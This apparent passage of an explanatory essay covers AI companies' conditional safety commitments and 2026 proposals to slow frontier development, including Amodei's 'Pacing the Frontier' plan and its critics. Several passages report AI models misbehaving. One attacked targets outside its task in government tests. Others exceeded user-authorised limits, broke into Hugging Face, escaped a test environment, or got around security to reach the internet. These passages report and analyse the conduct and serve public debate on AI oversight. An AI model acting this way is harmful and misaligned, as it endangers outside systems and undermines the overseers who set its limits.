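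Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works on this principle. It requires extra safeguards when models reach certain levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

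The change can be defended on the grounds that if a careful company stops and a careless one does not, the careless one may reach the dangerous level first. But whether Anthropic pauses now depends on its rivals' progress as well as on the danger, and it is least likely to pause in a close race, when every company is under the most pressure to take risks. In August the AI 2027 forecasters put the leading company's advantage at two months at most, so perhaps no company would ever consider its lead significant. The risk reports have been somewhat useful because METR could examine and criticise them, but a report does not by itself make a company pause.

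On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety framework. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

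The rating therefore led to restrictions on Astra but did not keep it off the market. A conditional commitment is meant to work this way, provided that the restrictions are effective. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The results show how much depends on the safeguards, but not how well they work.

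OpenAI went further with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving it after planning an October release. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what users authorised it to do. A capability threshold would not have caught this tendency, because such thresholds measure only what a model can do. The episode supports testing models before release. It is weaker evidence for conditional commitments, because outsiders had no published rule specifying what result would have been good enough.

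On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all the leading companies adopt common thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going beyond each one. For the first, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what their models are doing. OpenAI would also limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve.

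OpenAI would use perplexity, alongside other tests, to tell when a model has reached a threshold. A perplexity of 8 means that a model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely pieces. The measure is precise, but companies can compare their figures only if they test on the same text and divide it into the same pieces. Perplexity also would not have revealed GPT-6.1 Astra's fault, because a model can predict text very well and still fail to follow its instructions. OpenAI does not say who would decide whether a company had passed.

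### Slowing development to gain time

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. Little came of this until 28 July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the letter, they urged Washington to back work with other countries on the technology and rules that people would need to control how fast automated AI development goes (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures within days, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence.

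Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories of an open letter asked for the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. One can support this request without predicting that a slowdown will be necessary. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that companies and governments must prepare to cooperate before they need to, because by then it will be too late to start.

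Plans to slow AI development need cooperation because a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3. They can avoid this outcome only if somebody punishes racing.

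But a company that races alone may also be in serious danger of losing control of its own systems. If that risk lowers its gain from 4 to 2, each company prefers to slow down as long as the other does the same. The companies then need a way to check on each other more than they need punishments.

Amodei's proposals deal first with checking. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he set out three steps:

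1. AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei gave two reasons for acting now: AI was speeding up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

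Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. In Collingridge's terms, he believes that developers now know enough to use a delay well and can still change course. His view depends on two unproven assumptions, that safety research can make a lot of progress in a year or two and that the most dangerous abilities are not already here.

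### The case against slowing down

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support for Amodei, and Altman promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His example shows that a company can hold back a faulty product without an agreement. But a company has less reason to delay a product when the danger falls mostly on other people.

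Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If he is right that the race has a single winner, a country that slows down alone loses without making the world safer. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* was also hostile, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei had made this reading easier by also calling for restrictions on chip sales to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes.

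Both governments have nevertheless accepted weaker measures. After a summit in September, the US announced a channel through which it and China can report AI incidents to each other. A few days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Neither measure limits the pace of development, but both could help with the checks that a limit would require.

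### Delays since the summer

OpenAI has paused some of its training in response to things that had already gone wrong. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company did so in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission.

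In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic has transferred dozens of engineers to safety and security work, that more than 100 other employees will follow, and that smaller research projects continue.

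Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer over time. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days at first, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency could extend this period.

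Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, had compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible choice is to stop. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from critical levels of capability. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, which reaches the lower end of Amodei's range. These totals are the most delay the waits could add, since a company can do other work while it waits.

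A fixed wait matters more if the intervals between generations shrink to days or hours, as they could in an intelligence explosion. If every generation must wait before it can work on the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows about four. Companies could partly get around this limit by making each generation a bigger advance.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that Anthropic is keeping to its plan. Tech Trenches, a blog, points out that no outsider saw the original November date, and that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research. The company had also told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and it released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger still believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal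 consequences.

The embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem. They have started work, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits and risk reports will achieve much unless bad results have consequences. Amodei's proposed law would create some by letting regulators block a company from training, using or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

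Others want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Like the ban Yudkowsky and Soares want, this bill would work only if governments could enforce it, but it would not depend on safety research progressing by a certain date.

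Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". This commitment is also conditional, but he does not say what evidence would change the company's mind. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out it was wrong.

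Congress has not yet passed a law on the pace of AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that states have led the regulation of AI, but that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and calls for new restrictions are growing. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared politicians to Treebeard, the ancient walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If Anthropic is satisfied with its security in January, it will probably begin training its next model before any federal law on the pace of AI exists.
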